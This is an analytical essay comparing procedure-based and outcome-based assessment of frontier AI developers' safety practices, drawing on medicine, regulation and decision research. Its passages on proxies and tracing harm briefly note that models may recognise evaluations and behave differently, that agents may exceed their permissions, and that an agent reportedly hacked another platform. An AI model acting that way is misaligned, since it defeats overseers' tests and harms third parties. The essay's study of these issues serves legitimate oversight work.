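# Procedure-based and outcome-based assessment of AI developers' safety practices

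## Accreditation, rating and the two ways of judging safety practices

Several kinds of outside organization now test, rate or audit the safety of frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level of the time. Their methods draw heavily on older fields such as hospital care, drug research and finance, where assessors have long had to judge conduct without being able to simply count bad results. To see the difficulty, suppose a developer has finished a model that may help attackers break into computer systems but may also help defenders. Security experts disagree about whether to release it with safeguards or hold it back. The company releases it, and six months later an assessor has to judge whether it behaved well.

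Outcome-based assessment judges a developer by results, such as harms, incidents or the measured behaviour of its models. For example, a company passes if nobody has traced an attack to its model. Procedure-based assessment judges a developer by what it does to find, decide on and control risks, whatever happens afterwards. The assessor asks which tests the company ran before release, who saw the results, who could have stopped the launch and what reasons they wrote down. The two verdicts can differ in either direction, because luck can keep a reckless company free of incidents for six months or leave a careful one with an incident in its first week.

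### Structure, process and outcome

Medicine has debated for sixty years whether to judge care by its procedures or its outcomes. The physician Avedis Donabedian set out the terms of the debate in a 1966 paper, *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care*, reissued as Donabedian (2005). In his scheme, structure is the setting in which care takes place, including equipment, staff qualifications and how the institution is run. Process is the care itself, for instance whether the doctor took a full history and had good grounds for operating. Outcome is what happened to the patient.

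*Types of Health Care Quality Measures*, a guide from AHRQ, the US government's health-care quality agency, gives examples of measures for a hospital. They include the share of doctors with board certification (structure), the share of diabetic patients whose blood sugar the staff tested and controlled (process) and the share of patients who died as a result of surgery (outcome). For an AI developer, an assessor looking at structure would ask whether the company has safety staff with the authority to delay a launch. An assessor looking at process would ask whether those staff tested the model's hacking ability before release, tried hard to draw out everything it could do, and acted on what they found. The outcome would be the break-ins that people carry out with the model's help.

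Donabedian thought each approach had drawbacks. An assessor can check structure quickly, but the link between good facilities and good care is often poorly established. Outcomes convince almost everyone, since few people dispute that survival is better than death, and he called them "the ultimate validators" of care. But they depend on what medicine can achieve as well as on whether the doctor applied it. Many things besides the doctor affect them, some take decades to appear, and a hospital cannot tell from a bad death rate where the fault lies. AHRQ adds that statisticians can correct for how ill a hospital's patients were initially, though the methods are still imperfect. Assessing process is the most direct way to judge whether doctors practise medicine properly, but the resulting estimates of quality are "less stable and less final" because someone must first decide what good practice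 is.

The line between process and outcome is blurry. Testing a diabetic's blood sugar is something staff do, while controlled blood sugar is already a result in the patient. Donabedian saw a chain of means and intermediate ends, and classed the latter with process. A model's refusal of most requests for hacking help during a test is a similar intermediate result. For AI developers, it makes more sense to class measured behaviour with outcomes, since a company can get a good test result by running a weak test.

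Judging a process is only worthwhile if the process affects the outcome. According to Donabedian's later article *The quality of care* (1988), assessment therefore requires detailed information about the causal links between structure, process and outcome. Doctors can often get that information from clinical trials, but nobody can get it for AI catastrophes that have not happened, and this is probably the weakest point of procedure-based assessment.

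### Safety frameworks

AI developers' closest equivalent to a written standard of care is the safety framework, a published policy on how a developer will assess and limit severe risks from its models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company piloted one that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR's comparison of the documents.

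Most frameworks set thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk at which the developer commits to a specified response. Under OpenAI's two thresholds, a model that reaches "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release it. By METR's count, nine of the twelve companies set capability thresholds. All twelve described deployment safeguards and some form of accountability, but only eight gave conditions under which they would halt development.

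California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. An assessor can therefore check a company's conduct against a definite standard. But because each developer writes its own framework, it can comply fully while committing to little.

### Four forms of assessment

People use accreditation, certification, rating and audit loosely. The American Medical Association's ethics code, for example, groups the accreditation and certification of institutions together, but also uses certification for an individual's competence. In practice, the four differ in who starts the assessment, who pays for it, what the assessor gets to see and what happens to those who fall short. The table shows the usual arrangement for each, though every row has exceptions.

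| Form | Who asks for it | Who pays | What the assessor sees | What follows from failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accreditation: a formal decision that an organisation meets an outside body's standards, usually for a fixed term | The organisation | The organisation, through fees | Records, premises and staff | The organisation loses its status or never gets it |
| Certification: a statement that a product, person or process meets a set standard | The seller or the person | The seller or the person | Whatever bears on the standard, such as where timber came from | No label, and perhaps fewer buyers |
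| Rating: a published score or grade that compares organisations | Often nobody but the rater | Donors, subscribers or the rated company | Often only public information | A poor score in public |
| Audit: an independent check of an organisation's claims and practices | The organisation, its investors or a regulator | Usually the organisation | Non-public information | Adverse findings, on which a board, customer or regulator may act |

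Payment can bias any of these forms of assessment. Credit-rating agencies once earned their income from the investors who read their ratings. They began charging the companies whose debt they rated, partly because photocopying let subscribers share the ratings for free. The notes to *From Bad Pharma to Good Pharma* (2013), an article on assessing drug companies, add that charging investors had been much less profitable. An agency paid by the companies it rates risks losing customers if it rates them harshly.

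AI auditors face the same temptation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties and work on standard terms, so that a developer cannot shop around for a lenient one. It also recommends cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and calls for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the company they audit.

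An assessor's access to information matters as much as money. Brundage and colleagues reserve the term "frontier AI auditing" for work by third parties with deep, secure access to non-public information, which may include the model's internals, training and governance records, and interviews with staff. Auditors use that access to verify the developer's safety and security claims and to evaluate its practices against relevant standards. Paperwork is a poor substitute for such access, as an old medical case shows. In one hospital that Donabedian describes, the pathologist reported a disorder of the womb lining in 60 to 65 per cent of the samples from one common operation, when the true figure was between 5 and 8 per cent. An assessor who read only the pathologist's reports would have had no reason to doubt them.

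The bodies that assess frontier developers today differ mostly in how much inside access they have. Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested models before release, and Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding problems that developers then fixed. Private evaluators such as METR may also get inside access, but usually under individually negotiated contracts whose terms are rarely public, and the developer can have a large say in the timing, scope and publication of the work. Raters mostly work without inside access. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades companies in its AI Safety Index, and SaferAI, also a nonprofit, scored the published frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Accreditation has so far been discussed mainly for the auditors themselves. Brundage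 and colleagues propose a programme to accredit them and a separate body to hold them to account.

### Miller's proposal for drug companies

A similar debate about drug makers took place a decade earlier. In *Bioethical accreditation or rating needed to restore trust in pharma*, Jennifer Miller (2013), a bioethicist then at Harvard, argued that drug companies should voluntarily adopt an accreditation, certification or rating scheme for ethics. She cited a Harris poll from late 2012 in which only 12 per cent of Americans believed that drug companies were generally honest and ethical. The trade publication Fierce Pharma later reported that the share had been 79 per cent in 1997. The companies had already tried various remedies with little success. Miller argued that the scheme would help a company assess and improve its own processes, and would raise public confidence where the company had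 earned it.

Her plan covered four areas of conduct: the design and management of clinical trials, the release of trial results, marketing, and access to medicines. *Lost in translation*, a Brink News account from the people who later built a similar rating, describes the complaints behind these areas. Critics accused companies of designing trials to exaggerate benefits and of failing to disclose more than half of all results. They worried that drug makers paid for much of doctors' continuing education. Ethicists asked whether companies should test drugs for allergies or baldness on people in developing countries who lacked clean water.

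These complaints are very different. An assessor can find out whether a company disclosed a trial result, and hardly anyone will defend hiding one. The baldness trial is harder to judge because, even if the volunteers consented and were well treated, reasonable people disagree about whether the company should have run it there.

Pharma Marketing News' *Will Ethics Revive (Exhume?) the Drug Industry's Reputation?* (2013) compared the plan to a "Good Housekeeping Seal of Approval", included the views of several sceptics and identified the seal's credibility as its critical weakness. Miller's nonprofit, Bioethics International, eventually built a rating instead, the Good Pharma Scorecard, which ranks companies and drugs using public data. Such a rating needs neither the company's consent nor access to its files, but it tends to focus on what outsiders can measure. According to Brink News, the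 pilot began with the transparency of clinical trials partly because public data existed and partly because companies felt fairly confident about their record there. The makers also thought transparency was fundamental to the industry's other ethical problems. They may well be right, but a company could still run the baldness trial and publish every result.

### What makes conduct contested

The experts in the opening case may disagree for several reasons, and an assessor should find out which one is at work.

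Assessors may disagree about facts, such as whether a model gives an attacker anything he could not already get. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* includes excerpts on biological weapons which show that developers' own frameworks use different baselines for this. OpenAI's "High" threshold compares the help a novice gets from the model with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind counts the harm expected beyond a baseline without generative AI. Meta considers how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If rivals already sell equally capable models, a new one could cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Meta's, even if both companies had the same test results.

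Experts can also disagree because their values differ. Two of them might accept the same forecast of attacks prevented and attacks assisted but weigh them differently, because one thinks first of a hospital shut down by criminals and the other of a small charity that cannot afford a security team. More measurement won't settle this. Donabedian gives a medical example in which an operation's success depended on how the patient wanted to live. Surgeons regarded fixing a dislocated hip in a set position as good medicine, but the operation could cripple a Navajo patient who spent much of the day sitting on the floor or in the saddle.

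Or they may disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Both might put the chance of a disastrous attack at one in a thousand and agree on how bad it would be, yet only one would accept that risk. This is also partly a dispute about values, but it should be treated separately because a body with the authority to set a limit on risk in advance can settle it for practical purposes.

In *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, the philosopher Theodore Lechterman (2021) argues that accountability requires some agreement on who owes an account to whom, and by what standard. In his view, it mainly serves to check compliance with norms that people have already settled, and it cannot supply those norms. He thinks formal mechanisms can still expose and discourage egregious wrongdoing where people disagree, and that requiring organisations to account for themselves may help better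 standards develop.

### Minimums, goals and required procedures

Assessors can therefore ask for different things depending on how much people agree. Where nearly everyone agrees, they can set a baseline norm, a pass-or-fail minimum for every organisation they assess. An example is California's requirement that large developers publish a safety framework, which even people who disagree about releasing the hacking model can support.

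An aspirational goal is a standard above the minimum. Assessors grade a developer's progress towards it but don't disqualify a developer for falling short. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance that an audit can give, and recommend the lowest, which they equate with the best current practice, as the starting point for frontier AI generally. For the most advanced developers, they set the next level as a near-term goal. At that level, auditors would see more non-public information, rely less on the company's own statements and examine the company as a whole. The top two levels are not yet feasible. Treating higher levels as goals gives the best developers a reason to improve beyond the lowest level, without failing every developer for missing levels that none can yet reach.

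*Preserving Public Trust* (2001), an Institute of Medicine report on accrediting programmes that protect human research volunteers, argues that standards should in theory describe the maximum achievable performance. It also records the view that standards should address what an organisation does as well as what it can do.

In the remaining cases, like the baldness trial and the hacking model, people agree neither on the answer nor on which direction would be an improvement. An assessor can then require a deliberative procedure, which is a set way of deciding a disputed case, with named participants, recorded reasons and a power to say no. The best-known example is the ethics review board in research on human volunteers. The standards that the National Academies published in the same volume call for an independent board that knows the field and represents the perspective of research participants.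 Members must stay out of reviews where they have a conflict of interest. The board weighs risks against potential benefits, keeps risks to the minimum necessary and continues to monitor the research after it begins.

An assessor judging the release of the hacking model by procedure asks whether the people who decided had a stake in the launch, whether they heard the experts who wanted to hold the model back, what reasons they recorded, and whether anyone involved could have refused. The assessor does not need to know whether release was the right choice. If the only person who could have refused was the executive whose bonus depended on the release date, the company behaved badly, even if no attacker ever uses the model.

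## Deciding what can be judged by outcomes

Some risks can be assessed with little inspection of procedures. If a car's AI-assisted brakes stop it within the required distance, few people will care how the manufacturer runs its safety meetings. An assessor should therefore consider each of a developer's risks separately and decide whether it can be judged by outcomes. This is possible only if the assessor can observe the outcomes, count enough of them to distinguish skill from luck, and trace them to the developer, and if people agree on which outcomes are bad. Brakes meet all of these conditions, while the hacking model from the opening case fails nearly all of them.

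### What a government can prescribe

Governments face much the same choice when they write safety rules. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) divides a firm's activity into three stages: planning, acting and producing outputs, which include pollution and injuries as well as goods. A government can intervene at any stage. A technology standard prescribes the action, for example by requiring every factory to fit a certain filter. A performance standard sets a requirement for the output, such as a ceiling on emissions, and leaves the firm to find the cheapest way to comply. Management-based regulation, which rests on the same idea as procedure-based assessment, prescribes the planning by requiring the firm to study its own hazards, write procedures for controlling them and check whether the procedures work.

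Meat inspection shows why a government might choose to regulate planning. American inspectors traditionally looked at carcasses and smelled them, but this method, known as "poke and sniff", is a poor way to find bacteria. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began requiring meat and poultry plants to analyse every stage of processing, find the points where they could remove or reduce a hazard, set their own limit at each point, monitor it and correct any breach. Government inspectors review the plans and records, and they can also take samples, so the assessment still depends partly on results.

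Coglianese and Lazer choose between the three kinds of rule by considering how much it costs the government to measure outputs, or a proxy that tracks them closely, and how similar the firms are, both to each other and from one year to the next. If measurement is cheap, a performance standard is workable and usually the most economical choice. Measurement can be indirect, as when a regulator calculates a plant's carbon dioxide emissions from its inputs without installing detectors. If the firms are alike and their technology is stable, the government can work out a good method and require every firm to use it. If outputs are hard to measure and the firms vary or keep changing, the government can do neither, and the case for regulating the firms' planning is strongest.

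At any given moment, frontier developers train similar kinds of models in similar ways. But their technology changes within months, so a rule that prescribed a particular safeguard could be out of date before an assessor had finished checking for it. There is also no equivalent of the carbon dioxide calculation, because nobody can work out how much harm a model will do from the computing power and data that went into it.

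Coglianese has since reached a similar conclusion about AI. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue that AI has too many uses, and changes too quickly, for fixed rules to be the main way of controlling it. They note that under a ban on using race as a variable, a model can still learn to discriminate through postal codes, and the ban may stop its developer from finding out. Performance standards avoid prescribing a design, but the harmful outputs may be too numerous to list, hard to define or practically impossible for an outsider to monitor. In a handbook chapter, *Regulating Multifunctionality* (2025), they also expect liability after the fact to be weak for models with many functions. *A Comprehensive Review and Systematic Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Regulation Policies* (2023) had already warned that Britain's performance-based approach could end in catastrophe,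 partly because there were no accepted benchmarks for how well AI performs.

Coglianese and Crum make an exception for AI with a narrow, well-defined job. They see no reason to test AI-assisted brakes differently from other brakes. They also allow for specific rules for general-purpose systems. For instance, a law might require every chatbot to give crisis line details when a user asks how to hurt themselves, while the developer remains responsible for finding dangers that no law lists. An assessor can likewise judge one model partly by results and partly by procedure.

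In their 2003 test, however, Coglianese and Lazer take the purpose of regulation as given and assume that the government broadly understands what it wants, even if it cannot measure it. That is reasonable for food poisoning but an important limitation for AI. The test doesn't help with the hacking model, for example, if the experts disagree about its release because their values differ.

### What a clean record proves

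A catastrophe would usually be easy to observe, but there have been none so far, and that absence is much weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

Suppose that every developer has the same chance $p$ of causing a catastrophe in any given year, and that each developer-year (one developer operating for one year) is independent of the others. The chance of getting through $n$ developer-years without a catastrophe is then $(1-p)^n$. To find the 95 per cent upper bound on $p$, we look for the rate at which such a clean record would happen only 5 per cent of the time. Setting $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ and solving gives:

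$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works when $n$ is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

Nine developers over three years without a catastrophe give 27 developer-years and an upper bound of about 10.5 per cent on each developer's annual chance of causing one. If that chance were one in ten, the industry would still have about a 6 per cent chance of going three years without a catastrophe. The real chance may be far lower, even almost zero, but the clean record can't show that. Showing that it is below 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 developer-years without a catastrophe, or more than three centuries for nine companies. Even at 0.1 per cent a year per company, the industry would have nearly a 9 per cent chance of a catastrophe each decade.

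An assessor who has to grade one company is in a worse position. Three clean years for a single developer give an upper bound of 63 per cent on its yearly risk of catastrophe. A careful developer with a 1 per cent yearly risk would have a 97 per cent chance of three clean years, and a reckless one with a 5 per cent risk would have an 86 per cent chance. An assessor who began by thinking the company was equally likely to be either one should, after three clean years, be only 53 per cent confident that it was the careful one. A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence, but by then the assessment would be too late.

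These numbers are also too generous to the clean record, because the assumptions behind them don't hold for frontier AI:

- The risk isn't constant. A harmless year with a model that could barely write working code tells us little about a model that can break into a company's network.
- Developers aren't independent. They copy each other's training methods and safeguards, so one undiscovered flaw could affect several companies at once, and 27 developer-years may contain far fewer than 27 separate trials.
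- Someone has to notice the catastrophe. A thief who has copied a dangerous model may wait years before using it.

Counting conversations instead of years gives a much bigger sample for a popular model, but conversations aren't independent trials either. Once somebody finds a way around a model's safeguards, they can use it repeatedly and publish it for others to use.

### How results mislead the judge

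Even an assessor who understands all this may find it hard to ignore the outcome. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988), the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey ran five studies in which students judged other people's decisions. In one case, a physician chose to perform a heart operation that would add about five years to a patient's life expectancy but kills 8 per cent of those who have it. The students knew everything the physician had known, but they still tended to rate the decision more highly if they read that the patient had lived than if they read that he had died. Yet those the researchers asked said outcomes should not count. In *Outcomes affect evaluations of decision quality* (2023), Aiyer and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with 692 people online and found the bias again.

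An assessor shouldn't ignore results completely. Baron and Hershey's students had all the relevant information, but a real assessor has only what the developer kept and chose to hand over, so a bad result can be a reason to suspect that the company knew about a danger and left it out of the records. The bias is letting the result change the verdict on a decision when it gives no new information about what the company knew or did. One remedy is for a colleague who doesn't know how the release turned out to grade the decision from the file.

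Other experiments test whether the people being assessed decide better when they expect to be judged on their methods or on their results. In *Deescalation Strategies* (1992), Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw had students invest marketing money in one of two beers, told them that their chosen beer had done badly, and asked them to divide up more money. Students who expected to be judged on how they had decided put less into the failing beer than those who expected to be judged on results. This is useful for AI because a developer that has spent heavily on a model will be tempted to explain away a worrying test result.

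Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the wider literature in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999). They found that people think most carefully when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience that cares about accuracy and about how they reached their decision, and whose views they don't know. If they already know what the audience wants to hear, they tend to say it. This is a reason for assessors to announce in advance that they will examine release decisions, and not to reveal which decision they would prefer.

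But later work is less favourable to process accountability. In *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, Bart de Langhe and colleagues (2011) gave people tasks in which they had to combine several clues into one judgement. In three studies, process accountability helped when each clue added something separate to the answer, but the advantage disappeared when the meaning of one clue depended on the others. Deciding whether to release a model seems closer to the second kind of task, because a high score for hacking ability might matter little if the safeguards are strong and a great deal if they are weak.

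Tetlock himself was among the researchers who later found an advantage for outcome accountability. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Welton Chang and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters in a ten-month tournament to answer for their accuracy, their reasoning, both, or neither. Forecasters who answered for accuracy were more accurate than those who answered for reasoning, and the gap grew over time. Those who answered for reasoning shared knowledge more effectively, which helped people who read their explanations. Forecasters who answered for both were more accurate than the reasoning group and shared knowledge more effectively than the accuracy group.

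This is good evidence for judging people by results when results arrive quickly and often. The forecasters made many predictions and could learn from their mistakes. A developer trying to avoid a biological attack gets no such feedback. For more common problems, such as harmful answers to users or agents that exceed their permissions, a developer is in a similar position to the forecasters, and it makes sense to judge it by how many of these problems occur and whether the number falls.

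### Tracing a harm to a developer

When something does go wrong, it may still be unclear who or what is responsible. In 2018 a self-driving car hit and killed a woman who was crossing a dark road in Arizona. Coglianese and Crum recount that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but couldn't classify her or predict whether their paths would cross. The human driver, who was supposed to take over, was allegedly watching television on her phone. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's plans might have called for more testing at night. The death was observable and everyone agrees that it was terrible, but one can blame the software, the driver or the company's testing.

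General-purpose models make this harder because more companies are involved. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) describe a typical chain in which a developer trains the model, one or more deployers adapt it, a user puts it to work, and someone else is affected by the result. The developer knows the model's weaknesses but not how it will be used, while the user, who does know, may never learn of the weaknesses because companies keep such information to themselves. Some faults appear only when several companies' products interact, so nobody in the chain knows about them beforehand. Reed and colleagues conclude that regulators should divide responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge and control. Microsoft funded their work and, as a large supplier of AI services, has an interest in how responsibility is divided, but the description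 of the chain still seems right.

Agents (AI systems that choose and carry out their own steps towards a goal) add another complication. The user sets the goal, but the agent may recruit other systems or pursue the goal in a way nobody expected. Reed and colleagues cite a press report from July 2026 that an OpenAI agent had hacked another company's platform. They point out that the law doesn't normally hold people responsible for everything an agent or a machine does. Responsibility depends on what people could have foreseen and what precautions they took, so a court that starts with a bad result soon ends up examining procedures.

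With misuse, an assessor must also know what would have happened without the model. A criminal who breaks into a hospital's computers may have used two chatbots, a search engine and his own experience. Even with full access to his laptop, an investigator might not be able to tell whether he would have succeeded without one of the chatbots. Developers' frameworks use different baselines for this comparison, so an assessor's conclusion about who caused the attack would depend on which baseline they chose.

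### Proxies and their limits

An assessor who cannot measure an outcome directly can look for a measurable proxy. The obvious candidates in AI are scores on safety benchmarks, results from tests of a model's safeguards, and counts of incidents.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. China has gone furthest in turning one into a requirement. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) describes a national technical standard that requires developers of generative AI services to keep a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and another 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the first set and no more than 5 per cent of the second. The second limit is sensible because without it a developer could pass with a model that refuses everything.

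Such a standard is definite and easy to check, but it is only loosely related to harm. A user who wants something forbidden can keep rephrasing the request. If each attempt had an independent 5 per cent chance of success, at least one of twenty attempts would succeed about 64 per cent of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, so the true figure could be much higher or lower, and we can't tell which from the 95 per cent score. The successes also differ in severity, yet a rude joke and a usable recipe for nerve gas could each count as one failure out of 500.

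Outcome-based assessment can also measure the wrong thing. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general ability and found that many of the safety scores largely rose with ability. A company could therefore appear to become safer just by releasing a more capable model, even though that model may be more dangerous.

Tests of safeguards come closer to measuring the real risk. In red-teaming, testers act as attackers and try to make a model do something harmful. Success shows that the safeguards can be bypassed, but failure may mean either that the safeguards are good or that the testers had three days, little expertise and no access to a version of the model without safeguards. The assessor can therefore conclude little from a failed attempt without examining the test procedure to see how hard the testers tried.

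Incident counts record real events. Coglianese and Crum mention a public repository of AI incidents run by a private organisation, and favour a mandatory, central reporting system. But a count also depends on how hard people look. A developer with good monitoring, and staff who aren't afraid to report, will find more incidents than one that keeps few records, so it would do worse in a naive rating. Incidents would be a better guide to catastrophes if we knew how often minor ones become major, but nobody knows this for frontier AI. A rise in incidents at one company is still a good reason to investigate, though incident counts are a bad way to rank companies.

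Benchmarks and tests of safeguards are informative only if the model behaves in a test as it does elsewhere, and growing evidence suggests that it may not. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Joe Needham and colleagues, 2025) found that leading models could distinguish tests from ordinary use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio and colleagues, 2026) reported that this had become more common since its previous edition. A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily change its behaviour, but if it might, a good score could show only how it behaves when tested. Adding more questions of the same kind won't solve this problem, so the assessor should ask what the developer did to find out whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

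### The case for outcomes anyway

Despite these difficulties, outcomes still matter for frontier AI, because a company can follow procedures and achieve nothing. A Massachusetts law requires firms that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to write a plan for using less, and to have a state-authorised planner certify it. As Coglianese and Lazer note, the law doesn't require them to carry out the plan. More generally, they warn that if a regulator can't get a firm to take the public's goals seriously, the firm probably won't carry out a costly plan in a way that serves the public. An AI developer could similarly hold every required meeting and record detailed reasons for its decisions without changing when it releases any model.

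Assessing procedures can also keep developers using outdated methods. If assessors reward a certain kind of red-teaming, developers will keep doing it even after someone invents a better kind. Judging results leaves developers free to improve their methods. The public can also understand the verdict more easily, since most voters could say whether they would accept a given number of road deaths, but few could say whether a risk assessment was adequate.

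Hadfield and Clark propose "regulatory markets" as a way to keep these advantages. The government would set the required outcomes, either as numbers, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or as principles. It would license several private regulators and require AI companies to buy their services. Each regulator would develop its own methods, and companies could choose a regulator and switch to another. A regulator that failed to achieve the government's outcomes could lose its licence. California's Senate Bill 813 proposed a related approach. Clark works at Anthropic, a frontier developer that such a market would regulate.

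Hadfield and Clark's argument is partly about democracy. In the nineteenth century, engineers could write the standards that stopped steam boilers from exploding on riverboats without a public vote, because everyone agreed on the goal. AI standards often involve questions on which people disagree. For example, a technical report from the International Organization for Standardization lists statistical measures of bias, but courts and specialist regulators usually decide through legal argument what counts as discrimination. Hadfield and Clark want public bodies to decide what AI should achieve, and companies to compete over how to achieve it. Their argument is also a fair challenge to procedure-based assessment, since whoever writes the procedure can slip in their own value judgements.

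They illustrate the division of labour with seven imaginary private regulators of facial recognition. Three audit the training data, three run statistical tests on the system in use, and one asks a jury of ordinary people whether the system treats different groups fairly. Each country licenses the regulators whose methods it trusts and sets its own targets for how the system should treat those groups. This arrangement could work well because a facial recognition system makes many identifications and a government can check a sample of them.

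An obvious objection is that companies will shop around for the most lenient regulator, as the example of credit-rating agencies suggests. Hadfield and Clark answer that the private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on quality, because any that fell short of the outcomes set by the government would lose its licence. This works only if the government can tell when a regulator has fallen short. It can do so for road accidents, but for risks with no observable outcomes it has the same problem as the assessor.

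Hadfield and Clark use the example of biological weapons. The goal is to stop frontier models from helping terrorists make them, and the government would license red-teaming companies to test for that. Since nobody can wait for attacks and count them, an expert group would decide whether a company's testing justified "high confidence" that a model was "not vulnerable" to the best available methods of misuse. The group would also decide what those words meant, and revise its view as it learned more. Hadfield and Clark call this oversight by outcome, but the experts would be examining the quality of tests and making a judgement that other experts might dispute. It may well be a good system, but it is hard to see how it differs from procedure-based assessment.

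Someone has to define an outcome before anyone can measure it, and experts are far from agreeing on how to do this for frontier AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports a lack of stable scientific consensus and notes that existing AI risk management standards mostly predate frontier models. It places the choice of criteria, including how much risk is acceptable, at the start of risk management, before any search for hazards. Developers who choose their own criteria can pass by setting an easy target. A target set by a government has more legitimacy, but the government needs a fair way to decide between experts who disagree.

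### Sorting the risks

Assessors should judge risks by outcomes where the conditions hold, and by procedures elsewhere. The table applies this rule to six risks. The entries are rough judgements, and better monitoring or a new law could change several of them. Some risks need both kinds of assessment, because an assessor can count the small failures but not the large ones.

| Risk | Can an assessor see and count the results? | Can anyone trace them to the developer? | Do people agree on what is bad? | What to judge |
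|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted brakes fail | Yes, in standard tests and on the road | Usually | Yes | Results, with the same test as for other brakes |
| A chatbot tells a user how to harm himself | The replies, yes; the injuries, only partly | The replies, yes; the injuries, with difficulty | Mostly | Replies in tests and in use, plus the search for cases that the tests miss |
| A hiring tool favours men | Yes, with access to its recommendations | Partly, since the employer also chooses how to use it | Not on which measure of fairness to use | Results, once a public body has chosen the measure |
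| An agent exceeds its permissions | Yes, with access to the developer's logs | Yes, if it happens on the developer's own systems | Mostly | Incidents and their trend, plus monitoring and containment |
| Criminals use a model to break into computers | Only some, since victims may not notice or report it | Rarely | On the break-ins, yes; on whether to release the model, no | The release decision and the safeguards, with incidents as a warning |
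| Terrorists use a model to make a biological weapon | No, there are no cases to count | Perhaps, after a long investigation | On the attack, yes; on how much risk to accept, no | The quality of testing, the safeguards and the release decision |

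## Setting the minimum every developer must meet

An assessment scheme that failed every developer without a particular safeguard would lose the support of everyone who thought that safeguard was pointless. The scheme's minimum, or baseline norm, therefore has to be conduct that people can agree on even if they disagree about how dangerous AI is.

### Finding norms that rivals share

People can support the same rule for different reasons. The two experts who disagree about releasing the hacking model may both want the company to publish its test results, one because she expects them to reveal a danger and the other because he expects them to show that the fears are exaggerated. The philosopher John Rawls used the term "overlapping consensus" for a similar agreement on political principles among citizens with different moral and religious views.

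The Belmont Report set out the principles behind American rules on human research in 1979. Stephen Toulmin, a philosopher who worked with the commission that wrote it, recalled that the commissioners usually agreed about what researchers should do in particular kinds of case but gave different reasons. An assessor looking for shared norms will probably find more agreement by asking people about specific conduct than about principles.

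A candidate norm should pass four tests before anyone fails a developer for breaking it:

1. People with rival views of the risk endorse it. Someone will object to almost any rule, so what matters is whether those who think the risk small and those who think it large can both support it.
2. An assessor can observe whether the developer complied, at least with access to its records and staff.
3. Compliance is within the developer's control and doesn't depend on luck or on what attackers do.
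4. Nobody has a respectable defence for breaking it. A pass-or-fail verdict leaves no room for weighing good excuses, so the norm has to state its exceptions in advance.

### Five candidates

Publishing a safety framework passes all four. Anyone can check a company's website, and the company decides what goes on it. The best argument for withholding a framework is that parts of it would help attackers or competitors. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows redactions for this reason. The amended text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires a developer to describe and justify each redaction as far as secrecy allows, and to keep the full version for five years. IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* quotes the AI Alliance Association, which said the original bill's version of this duty would add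 "layers of busy work". Even someone who thinks catastrophe very unlikely could accept the extra work for companies of this size.

Testing before release also passes, provided the norm covers only new and substantially modified models. Hardly anyone would defend releasing a new frontier model without checking what it can do, but a company could reasonably skip the full tests for a trivial update. The second test is harder to meet, because an assessor can easily see that a company ran some tests but needs inside access and expertise to judge whether they were any good. A pass-or-fail norm can require tests of named dangers, with recorded methods and results, but it can't guarantee that the tests are done well.

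The duty to report serious incidents applies to what a developer does after something goes wrong, so a careful company that has bad luck can still comply. The developer may not know at first what happened, so the reporting period should start when it has good reason to believe an incident occurred. Assessors will miss some failures to report, but outsiders and employees will reveal others. The main difficulty is defining "serious", because any company that failed to report could use a vague definition as a defence.

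Whistleblower protection can be part of the minimum if it covers reports of danger or lawbreaking made internally or to the authorities. A company can reasonably object when an employee gives its trade secrets to a rival, but not when one tells a regulator that managers hid a test result. Retaliation is harder to observe because a manager can disguise it as an ordinary dismissal. An assessor can still check for an anonymous reporting channel, read the agreements departing staff sign, and interview former employees.

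Nearly everyone would endorse the fifth candidate, never releasing a model that poses unreasonable risk, but they would disagree about which risks are unreasonable. The experts in the opening case would both accept the rule and then disagree about whether the company had broken it. No assessor can observe the risk directly, and the company controls the release but not how many attackers will try to use the model. If it released the model, it could reasonably defend itself by citing the experts who thought release would help defenders more than attackers. An assessor who failed the company anyway would simply be siding with the other experts.

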